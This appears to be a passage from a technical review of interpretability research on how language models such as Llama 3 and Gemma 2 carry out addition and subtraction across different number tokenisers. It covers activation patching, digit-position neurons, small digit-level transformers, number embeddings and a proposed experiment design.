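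The researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each group in layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. Many had the kind of simple patterns that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and the pattern usually matched the group. For example, a neuron in layer 19 that activated for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron in layer 23 that activated for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The groups for addition and subtraction were also mostly distinct. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, the average overlap between the two operations was 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. This fits Nikankin and colleagues' finding that many important neurons serve only one operation.

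The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and choosing the highest-scoring neurons favours their explanation, because these are the most closely tied to one digit position. Other heuristics depend on more than one digit. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and the tens digit, and a neuron for multiples of 3 would depend on all three digits. Digit circuits could therefore contain many heuristic neurons but probably not all of them.

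### Gemma 2 9B before its first answer digit

The researchers used the same no-carry problems for Gemma 2 9B. The three-digit operands keep the token positions aligned, and the two answers in each pair always begin with different digits.

In Gemma, attention brings the operands to the last position at layer 28 of 42, compared with layers 15 and 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 39 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. This supports Stolfo and colleagues' account of the information flow better than the LLaMA test does, because the operands span several tokens in Gemma. Gemma may move the operands later because it has to assemble their digits first, but the experiment doesn't test this. The effect was also minimal for subtractions that differed in the first operand.

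From layer 28 to the end of the network, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to the hundreds group. The tens group was also large in layers 28 to 31, then shrank sharply. There was no units group. Patching the hundreds group raised the probability of the other problem's first digit by 87 to 92 percentage points, depending on the operation and threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this result is somewhat trivial, because the patch replaces most of the MLP neurons in those layers.

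### Three pathways or one?

The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic* states that digit-position circuits exist "independently of model size and of tokenization strategy". In their 2026 paper, Baeumel and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that tokenisation changes the mechanism. They describe three pathways in models with multi-digit tokens and only one in models with single-digit tokens.

The statements in the abstract and the later paper can both be true because they are about different things. The abstract is about whether a model has neurons that respond to a particular digit position, and Gemma has them for the hundreds and briefly for the tens. The later paper is about how many digits of the answer a model works out in one forward pass. Llama 3 8B has to work out all three at once, while Gemma has to work out only the first. Counting one pathway in Gemma leaves out the short-lived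 tens group.

The researchers examined Gemma only before it generated the first digit of its answer, so they don't know what happens in the next two passes. After Gemma has generated the `5`, the tens group might become large and a units group might briefly appear. If so, Gemma would have a circuit for every digit position over the three passes, as the abstract implies.

Alternatively, the hundreds group might consist of neurons that Gemma reuses for whichever digit comes next. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because every answer had three digits and the next digit was always the hundreds. Repeating the selection before the second digit, or on problems with two-digit answers, would show whether the neurons respond to the hundreds place or to whichever digit comes next.

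The result is therefore narrower than the abstract suggests. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 write a three-digit answer as one token and have partly separate neurons for each digit. Gemma 2 9B also brings the operands to the last position before late MLPs determine the output, but no one has shown that it has three separate digit circuits.

### Newer comparisons with Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

Two studies from autumn 2026 cover more model families. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 models, including Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3, OLMo 3 and Phi-4. Its 2,000 problems have two or three operands of two or three digits each, and half involve a carry.

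Their counterfactual prompts change the signs but keep the operands (44 + 22 becomes 44 − 22), so every digit stays in the same position whatever the tokeniser. They also score the whole answer by adding the log probabilities of all its tokens, which avoids comparing two answers by a first digit they share.

They identified the 1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on problems in numerals, and did the same for problems written in English, Spanish and Italian words. In every model, the neurons for numerals overlapped most with those for English, which was also the easiest of the three languages. Across the 13 models, those with more overlap tended to solve more of the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model solved a problem written in words, it generally relied more on the neurons for numerals than when it got one wrong.

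De Varda and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that a finding about arithmetic circuits extends across tokenisers. Their result matches the one from three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that symbols and words share late neurons. But de Varda and colleagues don't report results separately for digit-level and multi-digit models, and they state that their method can't identify the algorithm the neurons carry out. The method also changes only the sign, so it selects neurons that distinguish addition from subtraction and may miss neurons that respond to the operands the same way in both.

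The method also covers less of the calculation in a digit-level model because it scores neurons only at the last position of the prompt. Neurons there can affect later digits indirectly, but the method leaves out neurons that act at the positions where Gemma 2 produces the second and third digits of an answer.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten arithmetic and language tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Qwen3. They tested how well the circuit for each task performed the other nine, then grouped the tasks by the results. They compared the models' groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The index averaged 0.45 to 0.63 over the ten pairs of models, depending on the number of groups, though single pairs ranged from 0.20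 to 1.

The models therefore separate arithmetic from grammar in broadly similar ways. In both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for calculating with numerals was also relatively similar to the one for calculating with number words, while the circuit for spelling out an expression without solving it was different. The comparison shows only which tasks share a circuit, so two models could match on all of this and still add by different methods.

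The main experiments also use only the first token of each answer, which can distort a comparison between tokenisers. On word problems with answers such as 18, Gemma 2 2B scored 24.2% and Qwen3-1.7B 23.0%, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B scored 11.4%. If these scores count only the first token, Gemma has to predict just the `1`, while Llama has to predict the whole `18`. The smaller model could then score higher without being better at word problems.

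### How often do papers report the tokeniser?

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed how other researchers deal with this problem. They searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of four language processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) for titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic". They removed unsuitable papers by hand, which left 120 in which language models solve numerical problems. They then searched each paper for "token" and checked whether the paper described how the models split numbers.

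| Treatment of number tokenisation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State how the models split numbers | 11 | 9% |
| Use both kinds of model without mentioning the difference | 83 | 69% |
| Use only one kind without giving a reason | 20 | 17% |
| Unclear, because at least one tokeniser is not public | 6 | 5% |

Even among the 11 papers in the first row, only three compare models with different tokenisation schemes and discuss how the difference affects the comparison. Four others limit their experiments to one scheme and give tokenisation as the reason, two train their own models, and two mention tokenisation only as background.

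The survey counts a paper among the 83 if it evaluates at least one model of each kind, so the count doesn't show that those papers reached wrong conclusions. For example, a paper that tests a new prompting method on Llama 3 and Qwen, and compares each model only with itself, would count even though the tokeniser can't explain an improvement within one model. Most of the 120 papers concern benchmarks and training methods, not circuits. Baeumel and colleagues accept that the effect could be negligible in some papers and decisive in others, but they object that readers can't tell which. They recommend that papers report number tokenisation alongside a model's size and training data.

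### Why differences between families have several possible causes

Reporting the tokeniser would reveal the confound but not remove it, because Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also differ in training text, architecture and number of layers. Each of these can affect how a model does arithmetic, even with the same tokeniser.

The effect of model size is the easiest to check. Llama 3 8B and 70B split numbers identically, but the flip rates for addition in the 70B model are about half those in the 8B model. If one of them had used a digit-level tokeniser, a reader could easily have attributed the difference to the tokeniser.

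Fu and colleagues compared a transformer with an LSTM that had the same tokeniser (Llama 3's) and training text, which isolates the effect of architecture. Of the two, only the transformer had embeddings from which a number's last digit could be read. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network trained in the same way, came close to the transformer, with a kappa of 78% compared with 85%. Adding residual connections to the LSTM improved its result.

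Training can matter as much as the tokeniser. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a personal project page, compares two small instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 90% of its three-digit problems, while SmolLM2-1.7B, three times as large, solved none. Both models split numbers into digits, so the tokeniser can't explain the gap. The page attributes it to arithmetic training without testing that explanation, and it wrongly lists Llama 3 as a digit-level model. The score of zero might also reflect the prompt format, which strongly affected Qwen2.5's score in Rai and colleagues' tests.

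The evidence for a contrast between three pathways and one is somewhat stronger than a comparison of two models would provide, because Llama 3 and OLMo 2 come from different developers and both have groups for all three digits. For the single pathway, however, *Modular Arithmetic* has only Gemma 2 9B. Finding the same pattern in Mistral and Qwen would make it less likely that the cause is peculiar to Gemma. To isolate the tokeniser's effect, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers. The two-by-two experiment did this only for small models trained on addition, and even then the split of the operands affected which digits a probe could find.

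## How can arithmetic on multi-token numbers be studied directly?

Researchers can avoid the problems of patching without excluding multi-token numbers, but every alternative has a drawback. The most complete results come from small transformers trained only on arithmetic. In these models, every digit is a token and every problem has the same layout, so researchers can test each component at each position.

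### Small models trained on digit tokens

In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), Quirke and Barez analysed a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. It added each column and passed carries over short distances, but it failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222 = 100000, where a carry must pass through every column. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) extended the work to 44 models with up to three layers and operands of 5 to 15 digits, although the categories in its abstract add up to 40. The paper gives the vocabulary as 14 tokens but lists 15 symbols: the ten digits and the signs +, −, =, * and /.

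Each operand has a fixed number of digits, with leading zeros where needed, and the answer always has one digit more. For example, the answer to 12345 + 22222 is 034567. The model therefore never has to compute the answer's length.

A one-layer model in the later study failed on 12,621 problems per million, or 1.26%. Quirke and colleagues explain that such a model can pass a carry across two digits but not three. A carry travels that far when it passes through at least two columns that add up to 9, and in a five-digit sum it can start in the ones, tens or hundreds. With random digits, the chance is

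$$3 \times 0.45 \times 0.1^2 = 1.35\%,$$

which is close to the measured error rate. Adding attention heads to the single layer didn't help. The smallest model that solved the problem had two layers with three heads each.

### The algorithm on a sum with a chain of carries

The two-layer models sort each column into one of three types. A column that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry, a column that adds up to 8 or less never does, and a column that adds up to 9 produces one only if it receives one. If $t_n$ is the sum of the two digits in column $n$ and $c_n$ the carry into it, then

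$$c_{n+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_n \ge 10, \text{ or } t_n = 9 \text{ and } c_n = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the answer digit is the remainder of $t_n + c_n$ after division by 10. In 44444 + 55556, the carry starts in the ones and passes through every other column.

| Column | Sum of digits | Type | Carry in | Carry out | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 4 + 6 = 10 | Always carries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
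| Tens | 4 + 5 = 9 | Depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 5 = 9 | Depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 = 9 | Depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 4 + 5 = 9 | Depends | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 100000. If the second operand were 55555, no column would carry and the answer would be 099999, so changing the problem's last digit changes all six digits of the answer. The model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit. It can then reuse the same carries for the remaining digits.

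### How good is the evidence for this algorithm?

Quirke and colleagues treated each attention head or MLP at each token position as a separate node. They replaced a node's output with its average over a batch of problems, then recorded which answer digits went wrong and how long the carry chains were in the affected problems. They also checked which digits each head attended to and whether its outputs fell into distinct groups, as expected from the three column types.

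One five-digit model used 36 nodes. Nodes before the equals sign often affected several answer digits, while all the nodes at any one position after it affected the same single digit. All fifteen two-layer addition models had nodes for the column sums and column types, in positions where the algorithm could use them.

The models for numbers of up to 13 digits failed on at most 3 problems per million. The 14-digit model failed on 199 per million and the 15-digit model on 10. If the test problems were random, these figures are weak evidence of how the models handle the longest chains of carries. A carry that starts in the ones column and passes through all the remaining columns occurs in 45 of every million five-digit problems, but in fewer than one in a trillion 13-digit problems. Quirke and colleagues therefore also built a test set of rare cases by hand and added such cases to the training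 data.

The search across models looks for subtasks that the researchers defined in advance, so it could miss a different method that includes the same subtasks. Their map of a larger sample model locates the column sums and types, but not the step that links the types into a chain.

The same approach covers negative answers, which the single-token restriction excludes. Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition model into a larger one and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied nodes were still used for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer. Because the sign comes first, the model has to compare the operands before it writes any digit of the difference.

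These models haven't learned language or numbers of varying length. They show what a small transformer can learn from digit tokens, but not how Gemma 2 does arithmetic. Pretrained digit-level models often miss carries that pass through a 9, so they probably don't run this algorithm reliably, if at all.

### Years that split evenly in GPT-2

Researchers can also keep a pretrained model and choose multi-token numbers that its tokeniser splits in a regular way. *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2's tokeniser splits 1732 into `17` and `32`. The study used only years that split into two two-digit tokens, which excluded years common enough to have their own token.

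The prompt supplies the century, so the model only has to write one more token. The start year ends in 32, so any number above 32 makes sense. The metric is the total probability of the later years minus that of the earlier ones. The counterfactual prompt uses a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost no end years. In the circuit, attention heads copy the start year's last two digits to the end of the prompt, and late MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. The circuit kept about 90% of the full model's performance.

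This design aligns the positions and gives every possible answer its own token. But the century is the same in both years, so the model can ignore it and compare `32` with the candidates for the last token. The experiment uses multi-token numbers without testing whether GPT-2 combines their tokens.

### Scoring the whole answer

To measure only how well a model calculates, researchers can let it finish its answer. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues let Gemma and Qwen generate as many tokens as the correct answer has digits, then check for an exact match. The questions have operands of up to two digits and come in six wordings, and the prompts contain no solved examples.

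| Model | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | 10% |

An answer of 92 to 27 + 64 counts as wrong here, but scoring only the first token would count it as correct for Gemma. The table still can't isolate the effect of the tokeniser, because Llama is also by far the largest of the four models.

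Only the accuracy test in *MIB* works this way. The benchmark's faithfulness measure uses the difference between two logits, each for a single token. Its two summary scores for circuit-finding methods depend on that measure, so neither can evaluate a whole answer in Gemma.

A patching experiment can also use whole answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for 578 and 562 the difference in log probability is

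$$\log\frac{p(578)}{p(562)} = \log\frac{p(7 \mid 5)\,p(8 \mid 5,7)}{p(6 \mid 5)\,p(2 \mid 5,6)}.$$

The shared 5 cancels, and the other digits still distinguish the answers. De Varda and colleagues score answers this way. However, a single score covers several forward passes, so it doesn't show which digit a component affects.

An exact match also treats a near miss like a random guess. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, use a graded score based on the relative error,

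$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ -\frac{1}{M}\log_{10}\frac{|\hat{y}-y|}{|\hat{y}|+|y|}\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}$ the model's answer and $M$ the number of significant digits. (They add a tiny constant so that a correct answer doesn't require the logarithm of zero.) With $M = 3$, writing 400 instead of 398 scores 0.87, although every digit is wrong. Such a score suits missed carries, but it measures only how close the answer is, not how the model found it.

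### Splitting the same number differently

Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their tokenisers. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving one model the same text with different token boundaries. A tokeniser produces one standard split, but researchers can supply another sequence of tokens that spells the same characters.

*Tokenization counts* came close to this by using commas, although commas also change the text. The effect persisted when the prompt contained more solved examples. The gap that Singh and Strouse measured narrowed only from 27.1 percentage points with one example to 22.2 with eight.

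With an open model, researchers can change how a number is split into tokens without changing the number or the model. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on addition and subtraction of ten-digit numbers. Splitting the numbers from the right instead of from the left improved the model's performance. Splitting text into single characters also improved its performance on several language tasks, so it can evidently use token sequences that were rare in its training data.

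Results were less favourable in a test on IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, whose tokeniser has tokens for numbers of one to three digits. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, wrote a calculator directly into the model's weights, and one version output every digit as a separate token. With this version, correct answers on 60 school mathematics problems fell from 41 to 22. In 18 of the 19 new failures, the calculator's results were right, but the model then misread them, for example by turning 64 into 6.4 or copying only part of a number.

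The altered weights could have caused this, so Sah gave the unmodified model the same text and changed only how the last number was split into tokens.

| Last calculation in the text | Single-digit tokens | Standard tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 − 3755 = 1245 | Continued with 1.2.4.5 and answered 1.2.4 | Continued with 1245 / 15 = 83, which is correct |
| 5 × 250 = 1250 | Declared the result wrong | Continued the solution correctly |

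The control separates the effect of the tokens from that of the weights, but it consists of two examples, both from problems on which the modified model had failed. It shows that the split can make Granite fail, but not how often. The modified model provides broader evidence, since 18 of the 19 failures disappeared when the calculator wrote standard tokens. Qwen 3.5 4B, whose own tokeniser splits numbers into digits, showed no such loss with single-digit output. Sah's results come from a single-author preprint.

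The examples also test whether Granite can read a finished result, not whether it can add. A model may also do badly on an unusual split because the split is unfamiliar, not because it makes the calculation harder. Llama 3 given 347 as `3`, `4` and `7` is therefore a poor stand-in for Gemma 2, which was trained on numbers split into digits from the start. The reverse test is impossible because Gemma 2 has no single token for 347.

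A more modest use is to test whether a model combines the pieces of a number into one representation. Kaplan and colleagues split words that have their own token and found that Llama 2 formed a representation of the whole word at the last piece. The same experiment on `347` in Llama 3 would show whether the vector at the final `7` comes to resemble the vector for the single token `347`.

### One embedding for every number

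It is also possible to remove the split altogether, by computing an embedding for each number from its value instead of looking it up. One such method, FoNE, represents a number by its position on a series of dials, much like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. For whole numbers up to 999, three dials are enough:

$$F(x) = \left(e^{2\pi i x/10},\ e^{2\pi i x/100},\ e^{2\pi i x/1000}\right).$$

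Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which is the same as multiplying the entries of the two vectors:

$$F(x+y) = F(x) \odot F(y).$$

For 347 + 415, the dials stand at 0.7, 0.47 and 0.347 of a turn for the first number and at 0.5, 0.15 and 0.415 for the second. The sums are 1.2, 0.62 and 0.762. The first dial passes zero and stops at 0.2, so the three positions give 2, 62 and 762 without a separate step for carries.

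Multiplication has no equally simple rule. Kreitner and colleagues prove that each dial of a product depends on many dials of both factors, and that the calculation amounts to multiplying the digits in pairs and then carrying. In 23 × 45, the tens column alone combines 2 × 5 and 3 × 4. They propose BitTokens instead, which use the binary format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part. A sign, an exponent and a string of binary digits represent each number, so 347 is

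$$+1.01011011_2 \times 2^8.$$

The BitTokens paper reports that small language models using its method learn to solve basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The paper's criticism of FoNE supports its own method, but the argument about multiplication is a proof and doesn't depend on the paper's experiments.

Such encodings would give circuit researchers the advantages of single-token numbers for decimals and for products such as 8302 × 3529, because every operand would occupy one position, whatever its length. But the encoding also fixes in advance how the digits combine, which is part of what a study of Gemma 2 would have to explain, so a circuit found in a model with BitTokens would apply only to that model.

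### A design for a digit-level model

None of these methods shows how a pretrained digit-level model adds multi-digit numbers. An experiment on Gemma 2 9B could combine several of their features. It would start with three-digit operands and three-digit sums, so that every prompt has the layout of 347 + 231 and each digit keeps its position and place value. Fixing the number of digits would also help with longer numbers in Llama 3, whose chunks otherwise cover different places depending on the number's length.

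Each counterfactual prompt would then change one digit of the first operand, chosen for its effect on the answer, and keep the second operand at 231.

| First operand | Answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 347 → 547 | 578 → 778 | Hundreds only |
| 347 → 317 | 578 → 548 | Tens only |
| 347 → 342 | 578 → 573 | Ones only |
| 347 → 387 | 578 → 618 | Tens, with a carry into the hundreds |
| 347 → 349 | 578 → 580 | Ones, with a carry into the tens |
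| 367 → 369 | 598 → 600 | Ones, with a carry through the tens into the hundreds |

At each layer, the experimenter would patch the residual stream at all three positions of the first operand together. This replaces the whole operand and avoids hybrids of two numbers. Patching the positions one at a time would then show where the information is. When 347 becomes 547, patching the first position alone should be enough in the earliest layers. If Gemma gathers the number at its last digit, patching the third position should become effective in later layers, while patching the first loses its effect. If Gemma instead adds the digits column by column, without first combining them into a whole number, patching the third position should have little effect on the answer's hundreds digit in any layer.

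The experimenter would use a separate forward pass for each answer digit and measure the difference between the logits of the two answers' digits at that place. Where the digits are the same, as with the 5 in 578 and 573, they serve as a control because the patch should not change that digit. Where an earlier digit differs, the experimenter would run the later passes twice, once with each answer's earlier digits in the prompt. For 598 and 600, the experimenter would measure the tens digit once after a 5 and once after a 6. An effect that appears in both cases doesn't depend on which digit was supplied.

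Finally, the model would generate the whole answer by itself with the patch in place, to show whether the separate effects together produce the intended number. Measuring the second and third passes would also test whether Gemma's large group of hundreds-digit neurons is specific to the hundreds place or helps produce whichever digit comes next.

Some confounds would remain. Changing 347 to 349 alters the ones digit as well as the carry. A comparison with 348, which changes the digit without causing a carry, only partly separates the two. Supplied digits can still reveal a carry, even when the experimenter tries both versions. Fixed-length operands don't test whether the model can align the digits of 47 with those of 231, so the resulting circuit might not handle operands of different lengths.

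The circuit would also still include components that read and write digits, as well as those that add. Running the same model on a task that only requires copying 347 would identify some of the shared components, though a component could do different things in the two tasks. If the circuit differed from the one in Llama 3, the tokeniser would be only one possible cause.
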